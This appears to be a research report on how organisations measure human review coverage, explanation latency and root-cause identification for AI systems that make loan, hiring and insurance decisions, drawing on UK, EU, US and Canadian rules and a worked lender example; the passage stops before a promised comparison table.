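# Measuring human review, explanation time and root-cause identification in enterprise AI decision systems

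## The three measures and the decisions they cover

An enterprise AI decision system is software that uses a model trained on data to make an organisation's decisions or prepare them for its staff. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, insurers to price policies and settle claims, employers to score job applicants, and public agencies to administer benefits. The organisation remains accountable for the results, and three measures can help it account for them: the share of high-impact decisions that a person reviewed, the time it took to explain a decision to someone with a right to an explanation, and the share of the system's failures for which the organisation found a cause.

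### Scores, decisions and recommendations

Lending is the simplest case. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which developers run a learning algorithm over the transaction records of past borrowers, some of whom repaid their loans. The algorithm produces a model that takes in a new applicant's transaction history and returns a probability of repayment. The bank then needs a rule, often a cut-off, to turn that probability into a yes or a no. If the cut-off is 0.90, an applicant who scores 0.91 gets the loan and one who scores 0.89 does not. A wrong refusal can therefore come from a bad estimate or a badly placed cut-off, which is one reason Caetano and colleagues reserve the term "AI system" for the whole arrangement rather than the model alone.

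Agents that run on language models are at the other end of the range. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that complete tasks, use tools and interact with websites, often with limited human oversight. An agent that handles an insurance claim might read the claimant's letter, look up the policy, request a missing receipt, compare the repair bill with market prices and then pay or refuse. No single cut-off determines the outcome. It is also less clear how many decisions the agent has made, since requesting a receipt may delay payment by weeks and matter a good deal to the claimant.

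A system makes a decision when its output takes effect without a person's judgement, and makes a recommendation when a member of staff sees the output and then decides. Many organisations use both arrangements. The IEEE Computer Society describes tiered systems in which low-risk decisions run automatically, medium-risk ones go to a person when the system's confidence falls below a threshold, and high-risk ones always need human validation.

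In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a person or an AI system made a decision. A loan officer who clicks "accept" on every recommendation has in effect left the decision to the system. UK data protection law addresses this with a test of whether human involvement is meaningful. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines a decision as solely automated if no meaningful human involvement took place, and as "significant" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The term "high-impact decision" is slightly broader and covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person or on the organisation itself, as defined by the organisation's own rules or the law.

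The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while a decision is being made, from human intervention, which happens afterwards when someone asks for a person to review the decision. Both are commonly called "human review", but an organisation that counts them in one figure combines checks on every case in some class with checks on only the cases of people who knew how to complain.

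### Three formulas, several readers

The measures are these:

- **Human review coverage** = high-impact decisions that a person reviewed ÷ all high-impact decisions that the system made or shaped in the period.
- **Explanation latency** = the time from a request for an explanation, or from the decision itself where notice is automatic, to delivery of an adequate explanation.
- **Root-cause identification rate** = AI failures with an established cause ÷ all AI failures that the organisation recorded in the period.

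Coverage seems the simplest of the three measures, though it depends heavily on what an organisation counts as a review. Latency yields one value per request, so any monthly figure is a summary, usually a median or the share of requests answered within some limit. The median can be five days even if a few people waited three months. The organisation controls both the numerator and the denominator of the root-cause rate, because its staff decide what to log as a failure and when an investigation has established a cause.

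Boards, auditors, regulators and customers have different uses for these figures. A board sets strategy and delegates the rest. Caetano and colleagues argue that delegating to machines limits what directors can see, because management hands decisions to developers, who hand them to a system, and nobody in that chain may be able to tell the board how customers fare. Internal auditors check management's account independently. They are used to asking people to explain their decisions, which does not work on a system that keeps no intelligible record of its reasons. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a scheme in which regulators and compliance officers check compliance reports and audit findings against formal requirements, on a schedule or after a serious incident. Customers rarely see any of the totals and directly experience only latency, as the time they wait.

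A measure is a quantity, and a target is the value an organisation commits to reaching. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for writing the rules of AI agents in machine-readable form, gives an example from medical triage. The measure is the median time until a clinician has received and reviewed a case, and the target is 15 minutes over 30 days. The same measure could be used with a target of an hour, or with no target. A measure also doesn't determine whether higher or lower values are better. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) tracks an "escalation rate", the fraction of an agent's actions that go to a person for approval, and compares it with an acceptable range, because consequential actions proceed without review if the rate is too low and reviewers are exhausted by requests if it is too high.

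### No common definitions

None of the three measures has a standard definition. Their names are descriptive labels, and readers who search the trade literature for them will mostly find related measures.

Consultants and training bodies advise boards to track quite different measures. Minard and Mellendorf (2026), in *What Good AI Governance Looks Like and How To Prove It*, written for the accounting and consulting firm Crowe, recommend counting known AI systems, completed risk assessments, incidents and fairness audits. They ask whether people can override decisions but do not count how many decisions people review. Gartner's *8 Questions Boards of Directors Must Ask to Evaluate an AI Strategy* includes a human override rate and a mean time to detect and remediate errors. This time does not show whether staff understood the fault they repaired. EC-Council's *Board-Level Metrics for Measuring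 AI Accountability* (2026) instead recommends tracking the share of AI projects with a named owner, the exceptions managers grant to the rules, and near-miss reports. IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices* does include root cause, as one of many attributes for sorting incidents.

Two firms that both report 75% for human oversight may be measuring different things, because definitions vary between sources. *SCOR* (2025), a framework for responsible innovation, defines "coverage" as the proportion of AI systems that undergo an independent audit each year, so a bank could score 100% without anyone having looked at a loan. The "human intervention rate" in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) includes every test run in which the user had to do anything beyond the initial request, such as choosing between two readings of an ambiguous instruction. An executive in Senior Executive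 calls the override rate in high-stakes decisions "trust leakage". That term treats overrides as a loss, but an auditor might welcome them as a sign that reviewers are paying attention.

The fullest evidence that the disorder is general comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4) in March 2026. In this report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the problems that practitioners meet once a system is in use. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme and arrived at six kinds of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Rao, Keller and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and common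 terminology are all still "nascent".

Workshop attendees reported a lack of standards to monitor against, and one remarked that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The literature has no settled definition of an "AI incident", and each public incident database applies its own criteria, so the denominator of any root-cause identification rate depends on the definition each organization chooses. Open questions include whether existing metrics suffice, who should do the monitoring and how monitoring differs from an audit. Coverage and latency would fall somewhere between human factors and compliance, neither of which is well studied. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign of neglect by researchers. Compliance received comparatively little attention in either.

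The publication is limited as evidence because it records what invited experts said and wrote, concentrates on generative AI, and does not test whether any metric works. A credit-scoring team with decades of experience validating models may find the publication too pessimistic. But the workshops and the divergent lists both support the narrower point that nobody has yet settled what such measures should count. The law is also unsettled. The ICO's draft impact assessment of May 2026 refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* predicts that the regulator's statutory code on automated decisions will not take effect until 2027.

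### One lender's monthly report

As an example, an invented lender's system makes 100,000 automated decisions a month. Most are minor, such as moving a payment date, but 8,000 grant or refuse a loan and count as high-impact. The system gets 3% of those 8,000 wrong, making 240 errors in which it either refuses people who would have repaid or lends to people who will not. Staff review 6,000 of the 8,000 before they take effect. During the month, 400 applicants ask for an explanation, and the lender opens files on 20 AI failures, each of which may involve one wrong decision or a fault that caused many. The lender has not yet set any targets.

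| Measure | Calculation | Figure in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Human review coverage | 6,000 ÷ 8,000 | 75% |
| Explanation latency | median over 400 requests | 6 days |
| Root-cause identification rate | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |

The table does not include the figure of 240 errors, and in practice the lender would not know it. An applicant whom the system refuses never gets the chance to repay, so no later event can show that the refusal was wrong. Rao and colleagues list this lack of "ground truth", meaning reliable knowledge of the right answer, among the barriers to monitoring, because after deployment such knowledge is often late, expensive or unobtainable.

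Assume for simplicity that the errors are spread evenly. At 75% coverage, 180 of them reach a reviewer and 60 do not. The detection rate is the share of those 180 that reviewers correct, which coverage does not measure. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking, is a well-known obstacle to a high detection rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from 1999 in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

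An override occurs when a reviewer replaces the system's output with a different decision. In its audit guidance *Human review*, the ICO asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. A reader of the lender's report would want the number of overrides but could conclude little from it alone. Suppose the log shows 120 overrides, and each corrects an error. The detection rate is then two-thirds, but another 120 wrong decisions by the system still take effect. These are escaped errors, of which 60 were never reviewed and 60 were let through by reviewers.

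But some overrides may be false overrides, which replace a correct output with a wrong decision. If only 60 of the 120 overrides correct an error and the other 60 are false, the detection rate falls to one-third and 180 errors remain uncorrected. With the 60 mistakes the reviewers introduced, the lender ends the month with 240 wrong decisions, as many as it would have had without reviewers. Coverage is 75% in both cases, and the override count is the same.

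One way to tell the cases apart is for the lender to seed the review queue with cases it knows are wrong and check whether reviewers notice them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, uses the catch rate on seeded faults as an indicator of whether reviewers are competent and still paying attention. The ICO suggests a similar test called mystery shopping, in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information when a reviewer disagrees with the AI, to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. The lender would also need to seed correct cases, since wrong ones cannot reveal a false override.

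The median of six days does not show how long the slowest applicants waited, how many people never asked because they did not know they could, or whether the explanations were true. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision, and it can be low even when the rest of the system works. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) reports on a risk-scoring system in live use that flagged the right cases based on behaviour, while the component that generated its explanations kept attributing the flags to geography. If the lender had used that component, an applicant could have received a false reason within seconds, and the latency figure would have improved.

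The 80% rate describes 20 files, not 240 errors. The number of failures that never reached the log is unknown, as is the standard of proof investigators applied to the 16 files they closed. A file might name a data-entry fault when an outdated model and a hurried reviewer were also contributing factors, meaning conditions that together produced the failure. The rate also depends on how the lender classifies cases. If it reclassifies its four unexplained cases as customer mistakes, it can report 16 out of 16 for the same month.

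## The case for fixed targets

The lender's report gives a coverage figure of 75% but nothing to compare it with. The lender's board could commit to a fixed target, the simplest being that a person reviews every high-impact decision before it takes effect. Supporters of such a target can accept that reviewers make mistakes. They object to the usual promise of "appropriate oversight" because it lets whoever runs the review queue decide each month how much oversight is enough.

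### Reasons to commit to a number

A target of 100% makes each unreviewed decision a breach that somebody had a duty to prevent. If a refusal letter goes out with no reviewer's name in the file, the lender knows whom to ask about it. A written policy alone does not achieve this, as Uber's dispute with European regulators illustrates. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that worked with the Dutch one on the case, reports a finding that no human took part when Uber's system suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings. Uber plans to appeal, and a spokesperson said that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966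 million for automating driver suspensions*. The spokesperson's statement and the regulator's finding could both be accurate. If Uber had reported review coverage separately for each type of deactivation, these types would have shown 0% by the regulator's account, and managers could have seen this long before the fine.

A fixed target also lets an organisation calculate how many reviewers it needs. Suppose a careful review of a loan decision takes 15 minutes and each reviewer has 125 hours a month for the work. The lender's 6,000 reviews then need 12 people, and reviewing all 8,000 decisions would need 16. If the board adopts a 100% target but funds only 12 reviewers, the target and the budget in its own papers contradict each other. The gap can be much wider in hiring. The ICO's *Key findings*, part of a report on automated recruitment, describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications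 for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At five minutes each, one person would need about 22 working weeks to read them. If the company promised human review of every application and gave two recruiters a fortnight to do it, they would have 54 seconds for each one.

The staffing argument depends on a minimum standard for each review. Without one, twelve reviewers can cover all 8,000 loan decisions by cutting each review to just over 11 minutes, and the report will no longer show a shortage.

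Auditors like a rule that a human must review every decision because compliance is easy to test. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), tells organisations to record how a human took part in a decision. An auditor can draw 60 files at random and check each for a reviewer's name, the time of the review and the time the decision took effect. One file without a reviewer disproves a claim that every decision was reviewed. If only 95% of decisions had been reviewed, a sample of 60 would include at least one such file about 95 times in 100. A claim that review is "proportionate to risk" is harder to test, because the auditor must first judge whether the organisation graded the risks properly.

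The argument for reviewing 100% of decisions rather than, say, 90% is equal treatment. Suppose that 5,000 of the lender's 8,000 decisions were approvals and 3,000 were refusals. Reviewers who worry about bad loans might check every approval and only 1,000 refusals, which gives 75% coverage overall but only 33% among refusals. Reviewers who worry about unfair refusals might check all 3,000 refusals and 3,000 approvals, which also gives 75% overall. An applicant can tell from the overall figure whether anyone looked at their case only if that figure is 0% or 100%. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* makes the equal-treatment argument about hiring, saying that human involvement can serve as a safeguard but "must be applied to every candidate, not just those who score highly".

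The drawback of a 100% review target is that reviewers spend as long on clear cases as on doubtful ones. A lender that spent the same hours on the doubtful cases might correct more errors, but that would not help someone wrongly refused in a category the lender thought safe. To weigh this trade-off, a board first needs to know what the 100% is a percentage of.

### Which decisions go into the denominator

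The law outlines what counts as a serious effect, but someone in the organisation, perhaps a product manager or compliance officer, has to decide whether each system's decisions have one. The ICO suggests considering the effect on a person's finances, job prospects, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. It also warns that the same kind of decision can matter a great deal to some people and hardly at all to others.

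Refusing to move a payment date may lead to a missed payment and a damaged credit record for a borrower who is already behind, but the lender treats these decisions as minor. If 4,000 of the month's payment-date decisions carried this risk, counting them would raise the denominator to 12,000 and lower coverage to 50%, even if reviewers did nothing differently. The ICO advises organisations that cannot confidently separate serious cases from trivial ones to apply the legal safeguards to all of them. A cautious lender could use the same rule for its denominator.

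The denominator for coverage has to include all the high-impact decisions that the system made or shaped, whether the system or a person made the final decision. An existing register of automated decisions cannot supply this list, because the ICO's definition of automated decision-making excludes any decision in which a person takes a real part. Coverage calculated over such a register would be zero by construction.

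Fixed rules are another difficult case. Under the draft guidance, a system that accepts or rejects payment cards according to a list the business drew up is not making a decision of its own. The ICO takes the same view of "kill questions" in recruitment, the yes-or-no questions that filter out applicants who, for example, have no right to work in the UK. A credit score with a cut-off is different, because the system evaluates personal information before the cut-off applies. The distinction makes sense in law because a person made the rule, but it works less well for counting decisions. An applicant who ticks the wrong box by mistake is rejected just as one with a low score is, and a lender that replaced part of its scoring with a minimum income would remove those refusals from its denominator. It would be prudent to report the number of people rejected under fixed rules separately.

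Coverage looks higher than it is when some systems are not listed. Suppose the lender's marketing department has a tool that automatically grants or withholds higher credit limits 2,000 times a month, and has never told the compliance team about it. If the lender classed these decisions as high-impact, coverage would be 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%. The draft guidance has a similar example, in which a retail bank's profiling system decides on credit limits in real time and a human looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result.

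Such omissions need not be deliberate. *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), from Technology's Legal Edge, says that many employers fail to recognise that they use ADM at all. An outside list of tools helps to catch these omissions. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), notes that UK central government departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect. By November 2025 the register held more than 100 systems, so an outsider could check a department's denominator against it. The requirement does not cover private lenders, whose auditors would have to look for unlisted tools in software contracts and payment records.

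With agents, it is hard to define a single decision. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with an agent that takes five steps on each application: it requests documents, verifies income, searches for past defaults, estimates what the applicant can afford and proposes an outcome. Staff approve the proposed outcome in 6,000 of 8,000 cases. Coverage is 75% if each application counts as one decision, and 15% if each of the agent's 40,000 steps does. Counting steps gives a routine file search the same weight as a refusal. Counting applications can overstate coverage, because the agent may have misread a payslip at the second step and left no sign of the error in the proposal.

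The ICO's October 2026 call for evidence on agents suggests a solution. According to Legal 500's summary, organisations must assess the whole workflow, and a person who steps in at a single stage may not have been meaningfully involved in the outcome. The lender could therefore keep the loan as its unit and count a case as reviewed only if the reviewer was able to inspect the earlier steps and change their result. It would need logs detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did, which the ICO also recommends.

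### When a review counts

The lender's 75% includes only reviews done before a decision took effect. Suppose staff also check 1,000 of the other 2,000 decisions over the following weeks, and 200 applicants contest their decisions and get a human review. In 100 of those 200 cases, nobody had looked at the decision before. Suppose also that in 1,200 of the 6,000 early reviews, the reviewer only glanced at the score before clicking "accept".

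| What the lender counts | Decisions | Share of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Review before effect, excluding glances | 4,800 | 60% |
| Any review before effect | 6,000 | 75% |
| Review before effect or afterwards | 7,000 | 87.5% |
| Review before effect, afterwards or on appeal | 7,100 | 88.75% |
| Review on appeal only | 200 | 2.5% |

A lender that wanted to look diligent could truthfully publish 88.75%, but that total combines reviews done before a decision takes effect with checks done afterwards. An early review can prevent a wrongful refusal, whereas a check three weeks later can only reverse it, and by then the applicant may have lost the flat that the loan was for. The ICO accepts human involvement only if it comes before an organisation applies the decision to a person, while the reviewer can still change it. It also rules out ad hoc spot checks as a substitute, because some decisions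 will never be checked.

Review on appeal depends on people knowing they can ask for it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* mentions a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know of their right to human intervention in automated decisions. If appeals count towards coverage, coverage perversely rises when the system gets worse and more applicants complain, because more decisions reach a person. Appeals are more useful as a separate figure, alongside the share that end in a changed decision. The ICO advises organisations to monitor those outcomes, since regular reversals may point to a fault in the system.

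### Human involvement in law

Removing the 1,200 glances from the numerator requires a test of what counts as a real review, and the most developed test comes from the law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A human signature alone does not take a decision outside the article. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* says that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to count as the human intervention the GDPR requires where an exception applies.

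The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the reach of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency could disclaim the decision and the lender could not explain the score. The judgment matters for a coverage count because the decisive step may happen in another company. If the invented lender bought its scores from an agency and its officers nearly always followed them, their 6,000 reviews might make little legal difference.

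According to PPC Land, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also state that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even when a human alternative is available.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO, quoted by the law firm blog Inside Privacy, describes the change as one from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The new articles are in the UK GDPR's chapter *Rights of the data subject*. Article 22A sets out the test of meaningful human involvement and requires anyone applying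 it to consider how far profiling produced the decision. When a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

UK law therefore sets no general coverage target. It attaches duties to each decision made without meaningful human involvement, and an organisation may automate fully if it performs those duties. At 75% coverage, the lender must provide the Article 22C safeguards to 2,000 applicants. If the 1,200 glances don't count as meaningful involvement, that rises to 3,200, and the lender may not know who the extra 1,200 are. A practical argument for 100% coverage is that a lender reviewing every decision properly doesn't have to tell glances from meaningful reviews.

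The law comes closer to requiring full coverage when decisions use sensitive data. Article 22B forbids solely automated significant decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity, unless the person affected has given explicit consent, or the decision is in the substantial public interest and is also either necessary or authorised by law. If the lender's system used health data and neither exception applied, a human would have to take a meaningful part in every such decision.

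The ICO's draft guidance explains what makes human involvement "meaningful". It expects reviewers to assess the decision while their assessment can still affect the outcome, to be able to influence the decision and have the discretion and authority to alter it, to be suitably trained to understand the system's logic and limitations, and to consider the data and factors behind the decision. Reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision they make about a person. In one of the guidance's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement, because that happens long before any decision about a particular person. Entering the data that the system evaluates does not count either.

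EPIC, a US privacy organisation, responded to the consultation on the draft by warning of a "massive loophole" that could let an organisation escape the rules by having a human press a button after the system has made all the meaningful choices. The ICO's criteria exclude that arrangement, because someone who merely passes on the output has not considered it. EPIC's objection is stronger when a lender has to prove that a reviewer did consider the output, because an audit log records the same click whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on the file or two seconds. The lender would need other evidence, such as the time spent, the documents opened and the reasons given.

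The UK test is also provisional. Final guidance was due in summer 2026, according to Mondaq, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November, still refers to "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products". Article 22D also allows the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could change the lender's coverage by many points overnight, so a published figure should state which definition it uses and from what date.

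The EU's AI Act addresses oversight through system design and staffing. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a general share of outputs that someone must review, although the Act does require, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. A bank could comply with both articles while reviewing few outputs if its overseers were able to intervene. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III, which include creditworthiness checks and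 recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sets something like a coverage target for some decisions. Departments complete an impact assessment that assigns each system one of four levels. At levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement, and at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. Required coverage therefore jumps from 0% to 100% between levels II and III, so a department's answers to the assessment's questions can determine whether a human must decide.

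In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to provide suitable human oversight and accountability for high-impact AI, along with operator training and, where appropriate, a route of appeal. AI is high-impact under the memorandum when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. The memorandum does not set a proportion of decisions for review, and agency officials can waive the requirements in certain circumstances. An American agency and a Canadian department could lawfully run the same benefits system and report very different shares of decisions reviewed.

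### What the ICO found among employers

The best recent evidence on how these tests work in practice comes from recruitment. *Recruitment rewired*, which the ICO published in March 2026, draws on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most said their tools only supported decisions made by people, but the ICO concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it.

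The typical tool analyses a candidate's written answers or test results and produces a score for "fit", using weights that the recruiter has chosen for traits such as adaptability. Hiring managers see the scores on a dashboard and choose who goes forward. Employers cited this choice as their human involvement. The ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. It also often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

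In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. A count of clicks would therefore put the manager's coverage of the red group at 100%, when under the ICO's test it is zero. The candidates wrongly counted as reviewed are all ones the system marked down. To show this, an employer would have to report coverage separately for rejected candidates.

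The ICO describes a tension between using recruitment tools for efficiency and keeping people involved in every decision about every candidate at every stage. It found this tension most noticeable in rejections. This is to be expected, since much of the purpose of such tools is to reject large numbers of people quickly. The regulator says employers can either ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate, or accept that the process is automated and apply the legal safeguards. Many employers already had procedures that let candidates contest a decision or ask for a person to review it, which makes the second option easier to adopt.

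The thirty-odd employers who volunteered are not a representative sample, and the ICO stresses that it did not conduct an audit or investigation. Employers with something to hide had good reason not to volunteer, so practice elsewhere may well be worse. The regulator examined processes, not outcomes, and does not claim that any candidate suffered harm. The findings are good evidence that a declared review can involve no real scrutiny, but they do not establish how often that happens across the economy or how many of the rejections were wrong.

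### Published targets and surveys of practice

Targets that organisations might copy are easier to find than evidence for them. The IEEE Computer Society describes risk tiers in which a person validates every high-risk decision, which amounts to 100% coverage of the top tier. *Policy Cards* uses 15 minutes to illustrate how to write a limit in machine-readable form, and a lender would have no reason to adopt that figure. The firmest number is a legal deadline. The ICO explains that, under UK law, an organisation must act on a challenge to a solely automated decision within one month, with up to two further months if the request is complex or the person has made several. Organisations must meet this deadline whether or not one month is the best period, but a consultant's benchmark has no legal force and needs results to support it.

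Testing whether full review reduces errors would require comparing similar decisions under full and partial review, with the right answers known independently. The ICO's recruitment work contains no such comparison, and the NIST workshops described earlier found that validated methods for monitoring AI were still at an early stage. The case for 100% review therefore rests on clear duties and equal treatment. An organisation that adopts it to reduce errors is assuming, without this evidence, that its reviewers will catch them.

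Surveys suggest that most organisations would miss the target, though few surveys ask about it directly. The ICO's impact assessment cites research by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. An organisation that checks only one output in a hundred could truthfully say that it checks them. The figures also cover all kinds of AI, including uses that involve no decision about a person.

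McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, asked a question closer to coverage in *The state of AI*, a global survey published in March 2025. It surveyed 1,491 people in July 2024. Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees review all the content it produces before use, and a similar share said staff check 20% or less. The question concerned content such as chatbot replies and marketing images, so the result does not carry over to loans or benefits. It does show how much the wording of the question matters, since 84% of organisations can check their outputs but only about a quarter check all of them.

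Figures for individual sectors are less complete. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, which sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals reported fully automating rejections. It also cites a 2024 Bank of England survey of finance firms, in which 55% of AI applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. The Bank counted applications rather than decisions, so an autonomous application that handles a million cases counts the same as a pilot that handles fifty.

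All these surveys rely on organisations to describe their own practice. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using ADM. In its impact assessment, the ICO says these figures are low partly because many systems retain some human involvement and firms therefore label them "decision support". Its recruitment report found employers using that label for tools that in practice made the decisions. If this holds more widely, the surveys understate how many decisions take effect without a real review.

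## The case for matching review to risk

Full review gives every applicant the same protection, but reviewers spend as much time on a routine approval as on a refusal based on a contradictory file. Advocates of risk-based review consider this a waste of reviewers' limited attention. They want organisations to identify where the system is most likely to be wrong and where a mistake would do most harm, and to assign reviewers to those decisions. Under this approach, a board learns little from a coverage figure of 75% unless it also knows which decisions were reviewed.

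### More decisions for the same reviewers

Matthew Arthurs, a programme manager who has worked in insurance technology, argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* that AI increases the number of decisions but not the number of people who check them. He imagines an insurer that made 1,000 decisions a week before it adopted AI and 5,000 afterwards, with the same review team. The team samples 10% of decisions, then perhaps 5% as volume grows. The insurer can still document a human review process, but nobody now checks most of the decisions.

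A 100% target would put the invented lender in a similar position. Suppose its reviewers have 800 hours a month, or six to seven people working 125 hours each. That allows six minutes for each of the 8,000 loan decisions. If faster processing attracted five times as many applications, the same hours would allow 72 seconds each. Arthurs's figures are hypothetical, and the lender could hire more reviewers, but a firm that automates partly to save on staff is unlikely to hire in proportion to its volume. Arthurs concludes that there is "no universally meaningful percentage divorced from the decision being audited".

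Some measurements support him. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) describes a model that turns police officers' written accounts of road crashes into data, such as whether an animal was involved or a vehicle was going the wrong way. For each of 16 variables, the study calculates the share of flagged records a person would have to review for 90% of the flags to be right. Six variables needed no review, while wrong-way driving needed 72.2%. A uniform rule of reviewing 30% of flagged records would have wasted effort on the six and fallen far short on wrong-way driving.

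The amount of review needed also depended on the reference data. Those figures come from a comparison with a reference set that people compiled. When the official coded records, which are incomplete, were used instead, essentially every flagged record needed review for eight of the nine variables that allowed both comparisons. A lender that measured its system against its own past decisions could make the same mistake and pay reviewers to reproduce old errors, although coding a crash report is very different from refusing someone a loan.

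### Proportionate review in US insurance

US insurance regulators base their approach to AI on proportionality. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI on 4 December 2023, according to NAIC records. A model bulletin is a template that each state's regulator can choose to issue. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that roughly half the states have done so.

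According to Arthurs's summary of the bulletin, an insurer's controls should reflect the nature of the decision, the potential harm to consumers, how far people are involved, how explainable the outcome is and how much the insurer relies on outside systems or data. These factors don't set a target percentage of decisions for people to review. An insurer could reasonably let a system pay small windscreen claims without human review and have a specialist read every proposed refusal of a disability claim.

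The NAIC has been writing a set of questions to help examiners assess how insurers make such choices, and twelve states began piloting it in March 2026. The NAIC first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the new name was meant to reduce confusion, since the document is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

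Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes how examiners assess human review under the latest draft. They consider whether the reviewer is qualified to evaluate the tool and has real authority to change a decision, and whether overrides happen and are recorded. They also consider whether the insurer can show that the review process works, for example through override and escalation rates, and they can ask for supporting documents. An insurer that reviews a tenth of its decisions could therefore do better on these criteria than one that reviews all of them.

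The NAIC's working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at a meeting on 14–17 November 2026. Legal 500's article, dated 18 November, still describes adoption as a plan, so the outcome is unconfirmed. Even if adopted, version 7.0 would not set a pass mark, because the exhibits that contain the questions are optional and examiners use them to gather evidence.

The drafting also shows that who defines risk affects what gets reviewed. Insurers wanted "adverse consumer impact" to cover only effects that break regulatory standards. The working group refused, so a lawful premium increase or a refusal to renew a policy may still count. However, version 7.0 lets regulators leave simpler predictive models, such as fixed formulas, out of the inquiry, on the reasoning that insurers' rate filings already provide enough oversight of them. A simple formula could still double a customer's premium,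 and that customer may not consider the oversight sufficient.

### Two ways to spend 800 hours

The lender can compare full and selective review by calculating how many wrong decisions remain after each. Let E be the number of errors the system makes, s the share of those errors that fall among the reviewed cases, and d the detection rate. Then:

**Escaped errors = E × (1 − s × d)**

Reviewers also introduce errors of their own. If they review R cases and wrongly change a fraction f of the correct ones, they add:

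**New errors = f × (R − s × E)**

The sum of the two is the number of wrong decisions that take effect. In the table below, the lender spends 800 hours either on a quick review of every case or on a longer review of half the cases, chosen because they seem likely to contain errors.

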